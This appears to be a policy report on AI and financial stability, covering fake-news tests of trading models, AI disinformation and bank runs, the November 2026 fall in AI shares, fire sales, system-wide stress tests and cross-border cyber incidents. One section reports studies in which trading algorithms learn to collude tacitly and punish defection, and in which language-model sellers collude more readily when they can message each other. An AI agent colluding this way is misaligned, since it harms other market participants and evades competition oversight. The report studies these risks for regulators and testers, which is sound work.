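Two of the three models sold in at least 90% of cases in response to the Pentagon story, while the third almost always held and usually noted that the report needed confirmation. Testing only the third model would have missed this problem. Old hoaxes are also poor test material, because a model may have read about them. One model often recognised a false news alert from 2013, but it sold in 96% of cases when the researchers removed one name. Testers should write new stories and keep them secret until the test.

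### Whether false news can start a bank run

The FSB warned in 2024 that people could use generative AI to spread false information that causes bank runs, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025). The most quoted evidence is a 2025 British study by Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. They used AI to make false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was unsafe, and polled 500 people who saw examples. The news site Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. About 80% said they were likely to share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

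The researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to act, and that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million of deposits. They treated poll answers almost as if they were withdrawals. People in a poll have just read the material and lose nothing by saying they would act on it. At home, many would scroll past it, check with their bank or do nothing. If 1% of viewers moved their money instead of 40.5%, the £1 million would fall to about £25,000.

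Bank runs have followed false messages, but the cases that are easiest to document predate generative AI and happened when depositors already had good reason to be nervous. In June 2014 customers of First Investment Bank in Bulgaria withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) in one day. The authorities blamed a campaign of false emails and texts, but another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed a week earlier. First Investment Bank survived with official support.

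No public case seems to show AI-generated false information starting a bank run by itself. The most likely danger is probably a false story about a bank that already has a visible problem. During an outage, for example, a false report that hackers have stolen customers' money would seem to explain why they cannot reach it.

This is why the ESRB included false information in its scenario of a state attack, and why an exercise should combine an attack with false information. The organisers could simulate an outage of a bank's app at 9 a.m., release a false report of stolen savings at 11, and add a faked video of the chief executive at noon. They would measure how long the bank takes to deny the story, whether customers can verify the denial while the app is down, and whether the central bank and finance ministry give the same account. A good exercise would also include one alarming report that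 is true, because a bank that has practised denying everything may deny that one too and lose its credibility.

The exercise can't measure how many customers would move their money. Suppose the story reaches one million of a bank's customers, each with £10,000 on deposit. If 60.8% of them move all their money, as the poll might suggest, the bank loses £6.1 billion in deposits. If 1% do, it loses £100 million. A bank with £5 billion in cash could easily cover the smaller withdrawal but not the larger one. The authority should therefore test several percentages and report the one at which the cash runs out, which in this example is 50% of the customers reached.

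Companies' deposits deserve a separate test because they are large and mostly uninsured. If 100 companies with £20 million each withdraw, the bank loses £2 billion, as much as if 200,000 ordinary customers with £10,000 each left. The AI agents that manage companies' cash might also act on social media rumours, according to OSFI. An authority can show a false story to a copy of one of these agents and count how often it moves the money, which would be much better evidence than a poll and wouldn't frighten real depositors.

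### Trading agents that learn not to compete

Traders who know more than the market can earn more if they all trade less. Suppose two traders learn that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If each maximizes its own profit, it buys 4,000 shares. If they act as a cartel, each buys 3,000, pays a lower price and makes more money.

| | Each buys | Price reached | Gap to true value | Profit each |
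|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4,000 shares | $108 | $4 | $16,000 |
| Partial collusion | 3,500 shares | $107 | $5 | $17,500 |
| Cartel | 3,000 shares | $106 | $6 | $18,000 |

Cartels are hard to keep together because members can profit by cheating. If one trader buys 4,500 shares while the other sticks to 3,000, the cheat makes $20,250 and the other makes only $13,500. Human cartels usually need to talk, which leaves evidence.

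*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading algorithms could collude by trading less aggressively, without communicating. The main simulation had two reinforcement-learning traders. In each round, both were given the true value of a new asset and chose how much to trade. Other investors bought and sold for their own reasons, and a market maker set the price from the total orders. Each algorithm kept a table of how profitable each order had been in each situation. It chose orders at random at first, and later mostly chose the one that had been most profitable.

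When there was little random trading, the two algorithms settled about three-quarters of the way from competition to a cartel, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The middle row of the table has the same proportions. Nobody had instructed the algorithms to cooperate, and neither had information about who it was trading against.

The algorithms earned their extra profit in one of two ways. When prices revealed a lot about the other algorithm's trading, each held back as long as the last price had moved only moderately. After a sharp move, which could mean that the other had traded more, both traded aggressively for about two rounds before holding back again. Because cheating could trigger these unprofitable rounds, it was less profitable than holding back. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' information, the extra profit disappeared.

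The other route, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", needs no threat. Suppose a large order earns $20,000 on average, but random trading can add or subtract $30,000. An algorithm that loses $10,000 on early tries rarely places the order again. If it makes $50,000, it repeats the order and soon learns that the true average is lower. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, so both algorithms drift towards small orders. This happened when random trading was heavy, or when the market maker focused on setting accurate prices.

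Under both mechanisms, more collusion went with lower market liquidity and less accurate prices. Thinner markets could threaten the financial system, although higher profits for two traders do not. If a shock lowers prices by 4%, the same borrowing fund must sell $16 million of its $100 million of shares. If a thinner market makes the same shock lower prices by 5%, the fund must sell $20 million, a quarter more. Dou and colleagues did not simulate crashes, so the link from collusion to larger forced sales is a possibility that nobody has measured.

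### Would real markets allow it?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion", which he takes to mean a secret agreement, because they deny any agreement or intent. They define collusion by its results, as higher profits from trading less aggressively. The dispute matters a lot to prosecutors, because competition law mostly depends on evidence of communication or shared intent, but less to central banks, which are concerned with how much anyone can sell when markets are under stress. A speaker at the Canadian workshop warned against relying on rules about intent for AI agents, which may find loopholes in their goals that nobody planned.

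A better objection is that other traders would undermine the collusion. Under "artificial stupidity", when Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to trade more for a round, it made more money and the other did not respond. A newcomer that had not learned to limit its trading in the same way could do this every round. Collusion also generally weakened as they raised the number of informed traders from two to nine. Studies of product pricing also suggest that other participants can weaken collusion. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) shows in theory that high prices are harder to sustain with more competitors, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports experiments in which collusion weakened when some agents were less patient than others.

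The algorithms also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to learn. At one round a second during a normal trading day, even 20 million would take more than three years. Dou and colleagues point out that firms avoid this delay by training in simulated markets. But algorithms that two firms train separately don't learn from each other's behaviour, unlike the two in the study. Probably the most important open question about this result is whether they would still collude when they met in a real market.

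Evidence from other kinds of agents is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) simulated competing market makers and found that they competed without colluding, with one adaptive agent taking most of the business. Language models may collude more readily if they can communicate. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Agrawal and colleagues found that AI sellers in simulated auctions were more prone to collude when they could message each other directly, and that the tendency to collude varied between models.

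Collusion seems most plausible in a small market where two or three firms with similar algorithms do most of the informed trading. It would probably not last in a large stock market with many rivals.

An authority could test this by putting copies of firms' real algorithms into one simulated market. It would first calculate the profits under competition and under a cartel, and then measure how far the algorithms move from one to the other:

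(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Using the figures in the table, partial collusion scores 0.75 ($1,500 ÷ $2,000). The authority would then force one algorithm to trade more for a single round. If the others trade aggressively in the next round and later ease off, they are probably punishing departures from the collusion. If they don't react and the score is still high, they have probably learned to avoid large orders. Adding a newcomer would show whether the extra profit lasts, and a large forced sale would show whether the market has become dangerously thin.

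A rule against one kind of collusion could encourage the other, so it matters which mechanism is at work. Giving algorithms less memory would make it harder for them to respond to one another's past trades, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler algorithms may be more prone to giving up on large orders after a little bad luck.

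## Tracing a fall in AI shares and debt through the whole system

AI could contribute to a financial crisis even if every model worked as intended and nobody misused one. If AI companies earn less than investors expect, their shares and bonds will lose value, and investors who bought them with borrowed money may have to sell whatever they can. None of the four official lists of AI risks from 2024–26 had an entry for this risk, but by November 2026 it was one of the Bank of England's main concerns about AI.

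A delay in profits can be enough to lower the price of AI shares. Bailey included late profits among the risks from AI investment in remarks the Bank published on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). If investors expect a company to be worth $100 billion in five years and want a return of 10% a year, they will pay about $62 billion for it now. If they decide it will take seven years, they will pay $51 billion, 17% less. If interest rates also rise and investors want 12% a year, the price drops to $45 billion.

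### How AI companies borrow

The largest borrowers are the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run the biggest cloud data centres. They will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued worldwide by companies with good credit ratings, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). They issued less than half as much in 2025. Including chip makers and data-centre operators, the total is more than the British government borrows in a year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

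The Bank also estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. This is the total outstanding, including promised future payments that may never fall due, and not an estimate of what lenders could lose. The $305 billion covers only one year's new bonds.

Off-balance-sheet commitments often involve a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one project. For example, a vehicle borrows $20 billion, builds a data centre and rents it to a cloud company. To reassure the lenders, the cloud company guarantees that the centre will be worth at least $15 billion when the lease ends. The guarantee may cost it nothing today, but if demand for AI disappoints and the centre is then worth only $6 billion, the cloud company owes $9 billion while its own AI revenue is low.

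In circular financing, AI companies fund their own customers, much as car makers lend to car buyers. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker then reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid yet. The arrangement works if the developer eventually finds enough paying customers. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses a large customer and the value of its stake at the same time. An investor who bought shares in both companies to spread the risk would lose on both.

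Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has backed so many other companies' financing that some people fear a "Bank of Nvidia", according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Some private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the public bond market, have become choosier about data-centre deals. If one data centre misses a payment, lenders may refuse to refinance a similar one that is still paying, so trouble can spread even if nobody sells any assets.

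### The fall in November 2026

AI shares fell sharply after the American midterm elections, as investors reconsidered how much AI companies were spending and how soon it would pay off. In the week before the Bank published its report on 26 November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices then partly recovered, and Milliken and Seers report that the main share indices were down only about 4–6% over three months.

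Borrowed money made the fall worse. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds (private funds that often trade with borrowed money) had cut their borrowing, which added to the selling. It also pointed to recent swings in South Korean shares, where leveraged exchange-traded funds sold shares as the market fell. These funds are bought and sold like shares, and a typical one aims for twice the daily return of an index. With $100 million of investors' money, it holds $200 million of shares. If the index falls 5%, it has $90 million of investors' money and $190 million of shares, so it must sell $10 million of shares to restore the two-to-one ratio. A fund of the same size that aims for three times the return would have to sell $30 million.

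In July, the Bank of England warned about hedge fund borrowing in share markets and the growth of leveraged exchange-traded funds. Both later amplified falls in share prices, which is some evidence that the Bank was monitoring the right risks.

Borrowing costs jumped for American companies with very low credit ratings and for some weaker AI borrowers, but rose much less for stronger companies. The Bank judged that spillovers to other markets were limited. That is reassuring, but a fall of this size is a mild test, and the partial recovery helped investors who would otherwise have had to sell next.

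The effect of a loss also depends on who bears it. A saver who owns shares outright doesn't have to sell when they fall 10%. A $4 trillion loss borne mostly by such savers could cause fewer forced sales than a much smaller loss at funds with large debts. Losses on hyperscaler bonds would probably be small by comparison. If all $305 billion of the 2026 bonds lost 7% of their value, roughly the effect of a one-point rise in yields on a nine-year bond, investors would lose about $21 billion. The debt is more dangerous because companies have to repay or refinance it, whatever has happened to their share price.

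The economy can suffer even if no bank fails, because people who feel poorer spend less and companies that cannot raise money invest less. In July the Bank of England found that a hypothetical fall in AI shares could cut British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

### Working through a fire sale

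The fund in the earlier fire-sale example had assets of 100, debt of 80 and equity of 20, and it could hold assets worth at most five times its equity. A 5% fall in prices cut its equity to 15 and forced it to sell 20 of its assets, which left it with assets of 75.

The fund's own sale then lowers prices again. If each 10 sold lowers prices by 1%, this sale lowers them by 2%. The fund's remaining assets fall from 75 to 73.5 and its equity falls to 13.5, so it can hold only 67.5 and must sell 6 more. For simplicity, the example ignores the discount on the sales themselves.

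If a second fund has the same assets, debt and limit, each fund still sells 20 in the first round, but together they sell 40 and lower prices by 4%. Each fund's remaining assets fall from 75 to 72 and its equity falls to 12, so it must sell another 12 instead of the 6 it would sell alone.

| | One fund | Each of two funds |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 20 | 20 |
| Further fall in prices | 2% | 4% |
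| Second sale | 6 | 12 |
| Total sold when selling stops | 28 | 42 |
| Total fall in prices, with the first 5% | 7.7% | 12.7% |
| Equity left, from 20 | 13.0 | 9.6 |

With four such funds, each would have to sell 24 in the second round, more than the 20 it sold in the first.

The size of each sale depends on the fund's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its equity:

forced sale = (leverage − 1) × assets × fall in price

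If assets of 100 fall in value by 5%, an investor with leverage of five has to sell 20 of assets to return to that leverage, while an investor with leverage of three has to sell 10. Limiting leverage therefore reduces the first sale and every one that follows.

The price rule is the weakest part of the calculation. If a sale four times as large moved prices only twice as far, the two funds' first sales would lower prices by 2% instead of 4%, and each fund would then sell 6 instead of 12. The example also leaves out buyers. An investor with cash who thinks the shares are cheap could stop the fall after the first round.

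A fire sale can reach investors who own no AI shares. If the first fund holds 50 of AI shares and 50 of government bonds, and the shares fall 10%, it loses 5 and must again sell 20. It may choose to sell bonds because they are easier to sell. Under the same price rule, bond prices fall 2%. Another fund, which held 100 of bonds with debt of 80, now has assets of 98 and equity of 18, so it must sell 8. Lower bond prices also mean that the government has to pay more to borrow, even though its finances have not changed. The Bank of England warned that a more severe fall in shares could make investors sell government bonds in this way.

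### Margin calls and loans against bonds

Funds also need cash when prices fall, even if they have no leverage limit. Many of them bet on prices through futures, contracts that a clearing house guarantees. The clearing house asks for two kinds of payment, called margin. Variation margin covers the fund's losses so far. Initial margin is a deposit against future losses, and the clearing house usually raises it when prices become more volatile.

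A fund with $100 million of futures has paid initial margin of 5%, or $5 million. Prices fall 4%, so it owes $4 million of variation margin. The clearing house also raises initial margin to 8% of a position now worth $96 million, so the fund owes another $2.7 million. It must find $6.7 million in total, often by the next morning.

The fund could borrow the money in the repo market by selling a bond and agreeing to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. This works like a loan secured by the bond. A careful lender lends less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a 2% haircut, the fund can borrow $98 against a $100 bond.

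When lenders deal directly with a borrower instead of through a clearing house, they often lend the full value of the gilts (British government bonds) offered as collateral, with no haircut. Hedge funds had borrowed about £100 billion against gilts in November 2025, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*. If their lenders began to ask for a 2% haircut on all of it, the funds would have to find about £2 billion or sell gilts. A fall in AI shares could lead lenders to ask for one if they started to doubt the funds' financial health.

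### How a system-wide stress test works

Fire sales and withdrawn loans depend on what many firms do at once, so a system-wide stress test combines their plans.

The authority first sends every firm the same shock scenario. Each firm reports what it would do, such as which assets it would sell, how much it would borrow and from whom. The authority then checks whether these plans are compatible. For example, if five funds each plan to borrow £2 billion through repo from the same two banks, but those banks plan to lend only £3 billion more in total, there is a £7 billion shortfall.

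In the next round, the authority tells each fund that it can borrow only £0.6 billion. It also lowers asset prices to reflect the sales the funds will now have to make, and asks for new plans. The funds might decide to withdraw cash from money market funds, which companies and investors use much like bank accounts. The money market funds would then have to raise cash too. Ideally, the authority would repeat this until the plans stopped changing, but the Bank of England has used two rounds. In its first exercise, firms submitted their first-round responses in January 2024, and the second round was due in the second quarter.

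A central bank can also simulate the firms' reactions itself. This is quicker and can run through many rounds, but the central bank has to guess how each firm would behave. Guesses based on averages can miss forced sales altogether. For example, if one fund has no debt and another holds assets worth five times its equity, the most it is allowed, their combined leverage is well below the limit. A model of the average fund would predict no forced sales after a 5% fall in asset prices, although the second fund would have to sell assets worth 20% of what it held before the fall.

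In May 2026, the G7 welcomed *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report on good practice in these tests by staff at the Banque de France and the Bank of England. The report describes weaknesses in existing models similar to those in the fire-sale example. Many assume that somebody outside the model will buy whatever firms sell. Their price rules fit sales that are small compared with the market, and may overestimate the effect of very large ones. More complete models require every sale to have a buyer, but they are much harder to build and to apply to detailed data on individual firms.

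The report favours combining models with firms' own answers. The ECB did this in 2025 when it fed banks' stress-test results into a model that estimated how banks and other firms would react. Firms' answers have drawbacks too, because participation is often voluntary, important foreign firms may be missing, and a firm may check its figures less carefully when the results have no consequences for it.

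### What the first British exercise found

The Bank of England (2024) described its system-wide exploratory scenario as the first exercise of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses. The scenario began with a sudden rise in geopolitical tension, followed by ten days of sharp moves in interest rates and asset prices. It was severe enough that most participants would have to raise cash or rebuild capital, but no single price moved further than it had in some past ten-day period. The scenario also included the default of a mid-sized hedge fund, which strongly affected how the banks responded.

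British markets proved fairly resilient. But the Banque de France and Bank of England report that participants generally overestimated how much new repo lending would be available. A fund that expects to borrow £2 billion and gets £0.6 billion has to sell assets later, probably at lower prices. Participants also overestimated how much clearing houses would raise initial margin. This error is less dangerous because firms prepare for larger margin calls than they receive, though they may sell assets unnecessarily to meet them.

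The exercise led some participants to change their assumptions about other firms, and the Bank used the results to support its case for reforms to gilt repo.

French authorities launched a similar exercise in October 2025. They chose a ten-day market shock with a severity of one in 1,000 and did not tell participants what had caused it, whereas the British participants had been told about the geopolitical tension and the hedge fund's default.

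In an AI scenario, it would matter a lot whether participants are told the cause of the fall. If they know that AI companies have disappointed investors, a bank can look up which of its borrowers depend on data centres and cut its lending to them. If they see only falling prices, they are closer to the position of investors on the first day of a real fall. A sensible test could withhold the cause in the first round and reveal it in the second. Comparing answers from the two rounds would show how much banks would reduce lending because of a borrower's link to AI.

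### What the private markets exercise covers

The Bank's second system-wide exercise covers private markets, including private credit and private equity, in which investment firms buy companies, often with borrowed money. More than 40 firms are taking part, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year global recession, in which:

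- British shares fall 35%, and British technology shares fall 50%;
- the Bank's interest rate peaks at 7%;
- British output falls 4%;
- companies with weak credit ratings pay about 18% a year to borrow in sterling.

A company with £100 million of debt and £15 million of yearly profit before interest could pay interest at 9% but not at 18%. If it has to refinance while rates are at their peak, it may default, even if its rate a year earlier was affordable.

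In this scenario, software companies lose value because investors expect AI to disrupt their business, while a shortage of components raises costs for AI developers and delays the gains from the technology. A lender with loans to both software companies and data centres could therefore lose money on both.

This exercise is the closest thing to an official test of an AI crash, but in its scenario AI companies suffer from the recession instead of causing it. Trade disruption and expensive energy push up inflation, so central banks raise interest rates. If AI shares fell because customers weren't paying for AI, inflation might be low and central banks could cut rates, so the exercise may overstate borrowing costs for that case. It may also understate the risk from circular financing, since the published scenario does not include a chain of AI companies failing to honour their commitments to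 one another.

Bailey turned down a House of Lords committee's request to speed up the exercise, according to City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up 'shadow banking' stress test*. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*, the committee's chair, he wrote that private markets had not yet been through a macroeconomic stress at their current size.

### Where the central banks and the IMF stand

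The ECB and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee also highlighted the risks of an AI bubble in November, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). The same report says some American policymakers had suggested raising interest rates by half a percentage point in December. A central bank that fears a fall in AI shares may still have to raise rates, which makes a fall more likely because higher rates reduce what investors will pay for distant profits.

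The Bank of England has named hedge fund borrowing, leveraged exchange-traded funds and complex AI financing as possible amplifiers of a fall in AI shares and debt. It also wants reforms to the gilt repo market, which would help most if hedge funds had to sell bonds. In May 2026 the ECB and the euro area's national central banks proposed system-wide stress tests for Europe, according to A&O Shearman's *Eurosystem report on strengthening the macroprudential framework for NBFI* (2026). They also want a way to limit the danger from funds that let investors withdraw faster than the fund can sell its assets. This would help most if ordinary investors rushed to withdraw from AI funds.

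*Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (Adrian, IMF, 2025) stressed how little authorities know about lenders and investors other than banks. Many face lighter rules than banks and disclose little about their assets and debts. These non-banks account for half of daily foreign exchange trading, more than twice their share 25 years earlier. Adrian's argument is about non-banks in general, but it applies well to AI financing, since funds and private lenders provide much of the borrowed money.

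### Whether banks could absorb the losses

The Bank of England thinks British banks could keep lending even if conditions became much worse than it expects. They have plenty of capital and liquid assets, and few of their loans are going bad. Earlier stress tests used far more severe conditions than the current outlook. Lending to British households and businesses in the third quarter of 2026 was 9% higher than a year earlier.

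A calculation supports this view. A bank that lends 80 to the fund in the fire-sale example loses nothing unless the fund's assets of 100 fall by more than 20%. If they fall by 30% before anyone can sell, the bank recovers 70 and loses 12.5% of its loan. The large bank in the earlier fraud example, which earned £5 billion a year, would have to lend £40 billion to funds like this one to lose a year's earnings in a 30% fall.

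But a bank can protect itself in ways that hurt others. It can demand more collateral, raise its haircut or refuse to renew a loan, and each of these may force a fund to sell. If a test counted only the bank's losses, refusing to renew the loan would look like a success. It would be better to report how much lending each bank withdrew as well as how much it lost.

The Bank is also loosening its capital rules. Together, the changes it announced in July and November would lower major British banks' requirements for the main type of capital by about 0.5% of their risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are). The FPC argues that the rules will still be strong enough and that lower requirements will help banks lend to households and businesses. It acknowledges that lower requirements might also let funds borrow more, and is relying on reforms, such as those to gilt repo, to control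 that risk. But it plans to publish only a roadmap for the gilt repo reforms in the first half of 2027, when it will be consulting on the lower requirements. Banks could therefore have more room to lend to hedge funds before the safeguards are in place.

On this evidence, a fall like the one in November would be very unlikely to bring down a large British bank. A much larger fall would be more likely to do damage by making credit expensive and disrupting bond markets than by causing such a bank to fail.

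### What the data leave out

To trace the effects of a fall in the value of AI debt, an authority would need to know who holds the bonds, who guaranteed the loans and which holders had themselves borrowed. No single authority has all of this information. The Bank of England says complex structures and circular financing make it harder to see where losses would end up.

Hedge funds are difficult to follow because they often borrow from several banks. A fund with $2 billion of its own money might borrow $2 billion from each of four banks and buy $10 billion of AI shares. Each bank would hold $2.5 billion of those shares as security and might plan to sell them if the fund got into trouble. The market would then have to absorb $10 billion of sales, but no bank would know that from its own records.

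In private credit, loans rarely change hands, so there may be no market price to show that a borrower is in trouble. The House of Lords committee warned in January 2026 that data on private markets were insufficient. The Banque de France and the Bank of England say that national data are detailed but cover too little of the financial system, while cross-border data cover more of it less accurately. They also describe large financial groups as a blind spot in current models. A bank and a fund manager in the same group might look separate in the data even if the bank would rescue the manager's funds.

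In its communiqué welcoming the report on these tests, the G7 encouraged the FSB's work on non-bank data and planned a workshop on private credit for the second half of 2026. Meanwhile, a tester can work backwards by asking how far AI shares would have to fall before a bank lost a year's earnings or the repo market ran short of lenders. This would not reveal the exact holdings, but it would show which missing figures could change the result.

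### Adding a cyber outage to the same test

The Banque de France and the Bank of England report that authorities and firms consider system-wide tests well suited to AI risks and to scenarios that combine a financial shock with an operational one. An outage would fit better in a ten-day market exercise than in the five-year private markets exercise, because a few days of missed payments would hardly show up in yearly figures.

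In the single-fund example, prices have fallen 5%, and the fund has sold 20 of shares and must pay that money to its lender today. But a cyber attack has hit the fund's bank, which can receive the money but cannot send it on. The lender knows only that it has not been paid. If it assumes that the fund has failed and sells the fund's remaining 75 of shares, prices fall another 7.5%.

| Test | Shares sold | Further fall in prices |
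|---|---|---|
| Market fall only | 28 | 2.8% |
| Outage only | None | None |
| Both, and the lender sells | 95 | About 9% |
| Both, and the lender waits a day | 28, partly a day late | 2.8% |

Running the two shocks separately and adding the results would miss most of the damage. The comparison also suggests a cheap remedy, agreeing in advance how long lenders and clearing houses will wait when an outage delays a payment. Waiting is risky if prices are still falling, so a lender would want quick proof that the fund's bank caused the delay. The test could measure how long getting that proof takes.

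The order of events also matters, since an attack through a well-known AI model could set off the fall in AI shares. An outage at a stock exchange would instead stop anyone from selling there until it reopened.

Hyperscalers borrow from financial firms as well as supplying them. A bank that owns £2 billion of a cloud company's bonds and runs its payment software on that company's computers could lose money on the bonds and be unable to process payments on the same day. From 18 March 2027, British firms will have to report their important outside suppliers to regulators in a common format. The Bank of England could match those reports with firms' holdings of shares, bonds and loans, and include the most exposed firms in the test.

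## Testing how disruption crosses borders

A bank, the cloud company that runs its payment software and the investors who own that company's bonds are often in three countries, each with its own central bank and supervisors. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes Bailey's August letter to the G20, in which he warned that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". Most stress tests cover only one country or the euro area.

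### Five routes between countries

Disruption crosses borders most directly through a shared foreign supplier. If a German bank and a Caribbean bank rent computers from the same American company, an outage there can stop both.

Disruption can also cross borders through a global bank's branches. A branch is legally part of the same company as its head office and usually shares its computers and cash, so supervisors in the branch's country depend heavily on what the head office's supervisor tells them. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital, although it may use the same computers.

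Payment and clearing systems also connect countries, because every currency trade involves a payment in each currency. In 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt after it had received Deutsche marks from other banks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in New York, where the business day had just begun. Many currency trades now go through systems that release neither payment until both have arrived. If one side fails to pay, the other gets its money back, but it may still need the currency it was due that day.

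Banks that borrow in a foreign currency have a further problem, because their own central bank cannot create that currency. The ECB can lend a French bank dollars if it first gets them from the Federal Reserve through a swap line, an arrangement in which two central banks exchange currencies and later reverse the trade. The Federal Reserve made its swap lines with five central banks permanent in 2013. Most countries have no such line and rely on their dollar reserves.

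A loss of confidence can spread between two countries even when no contract or payment links them. The ESRB warns that repeated disruptions, even short ones, could make people move money to other jurisdictions. Weak defences could also raise borrowing costs for the whole EU financial system.

### One incident, hour by hour

The incident below is hypothetical, although the authorities are real.

| Hour | Event | Who has the facts | Who can act |
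|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An American cloud company finds an intruder and shuts down its payment service | The cloud company | The cloud company can restart the service |
| 1 | A German bank can no longer send payments | The bank, which tells the ECB at hour 3 | Euro area central banks can lend euros to the banks expecting its money |
| 2 | The bank's London branch stops too | Head office in Germany | The Bank of England can lend pounds to banks in London |
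| 4 | A London clearing house is missing €500 million of margin from the bank | The clearing house sees the gap but not the cause | The clearing house can wait or declare a default |
| 7 | A French bank doesn't receive $3 billion, and American lenders refuse to renew $2 billion of its loans | The French bank and its lenders | The Federal Reserve can supply dollars |
| 10 | A bank in Barbados that pays foreign bills through the London branch cannot pay for fuel | The London branch | The Central Bank of Barbados can supply dollars, but cannot repair the route |
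| 12 | A false report claims that hackers have emptied accounts at the German bank | The bank and the ECB | Each country's authorities can reassure their own public |

The clearing house needs to learn the cause quickly. Suppose the ECB tells the Bank of England at hour 4, which then tells the clearing house at hour 5. If the clearing house's rules let it wait until hour 6, it learns in time that the bank has the money but cannot send it. But if the ECB needs three hours instead of one to approve the release of confidential information, the clearing house won't find out until hour 7. By then it may have declared a default and started closing the bank's trades.

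The French bank needs dollars as well as information. It has $1 billion in cash, but it was counting on the missing $3 billion for its own payments and must now repay another $2 billion, so it is $4 billion short. It may have plenty of euros but still struggle to get dollars that afternoon. The ECB normally lends dollars at scheduled auctions, so a same-day loan might need a special arrangement with the Federal Reserve. If the French bank has a New York branch with suitable collateral, the branch could try to borrow from the Federal Reserve directly.

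### Reporting the same incident in the same way

The German bank might report a supplier failure, its London branch a payment outage and the French bank a dollar shortage. An official who read all three reports could easily mistake one disruption for three separate incidents.

In April 2025 the FSB completed a common format for such reports, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, or FIRE. It gives firms standard fields for what happened, its effects and how it ended, and firms can update a report as they learn more. Countries can adopt all, part or none of it. If the three reports identified the cloud company in the same way, a computer could match them in minutes.

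But a common format does not make reports arrive sooner or give other countries the right to see them. Under DORA, a bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it. An American rule that took effect in 2022 allows up to 36 hours after a bank determines that it has had a serious incident. Every event in the table happens within 12 hours, so the authorities would have to make most of their decisions by telephone, using early accounts that might be wrong.

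### What the G7 has rehearsed

The G7's Cyber Expert Group has held exercises to practise this sort of contact. Its 2024 exercise aimed to improve how the seven countries' financial authorities coordinate and communicate during a major cross-border cyber incident. The group completed another on 18 May 2026, the day the finance ministers met in Paris and shortly before they published their commitment to map AI-related cyber risks.

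The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes a simulated large-scale attack on all seven countries. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part. They tested improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication identified in earlier simulations and workshops. The group also adopted a long-term plan to hold exercises more often.

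The Bank of Canada (2026) published much the same announcement, with its governor, Tiff Macklem, saying that the exercises let countries test and align their preparations. Neither announcement reports how long decisions took, what went wrong or how much money banks would have lost. Neither mentions AI in the scenario or names a bank or technology company as a participant. Some secrecy is justified, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but the group could safely publish a few figures, such as how long all seven countries took to agree on the cause.

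Such an exercise measures how well officials communicate, not how much cash the banks have, so even a perfect performance would not show that the financial system could survive the attack. Suppose the ECB, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve all know by hour 5 what has happened. The exercise would give the same result whether the French bank had $6 billion in cash, which would let it meet its payments and repay its lenders, or $1 billion, in which case it would need help to do so.

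A coordination exercise can still reveal some failures. If an official takes six hours to find out whom to call at a foreign central bank, the clearing house may declare an unnecessary default even if the German bank has plenty of money.

To measure losses, the authorities would have to link their national tests. Suppose an outage in Britain leaves $10 billion of payments to Japanese banks unpaid, and those banks have $6 billion to spare. They then cannot make $4 billion of their own payments, including $3 billion owed to British banks. If the British authorities assumed in their test that foreign payments would arrive on time, they would leave out that $3 billion. The Japanese authorities could send Britain the total without revealing any bank's records, and Britain could rerun its test.

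The total would not show whether 30 British banks were each missing $100 million, which they could probably manage, or one bank was missing all $3 billion. The authorities would need to share at least the largest amounts missing at individual banks. That is a much bigger request than asking officials to join a call, which may be one reason coordination exercises are easier to arrange.

### Who gets the best models

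Banks have had uneven access to the AI models that help them find flaws in their own software. According to the ESRB, Anthropic and OpenAI first gave access to their models with advanced cyber capabilities mainly to American institutions, then to institutions in a few other countries, none of them in the EU. They later included some EU institutions, though not from every member state.

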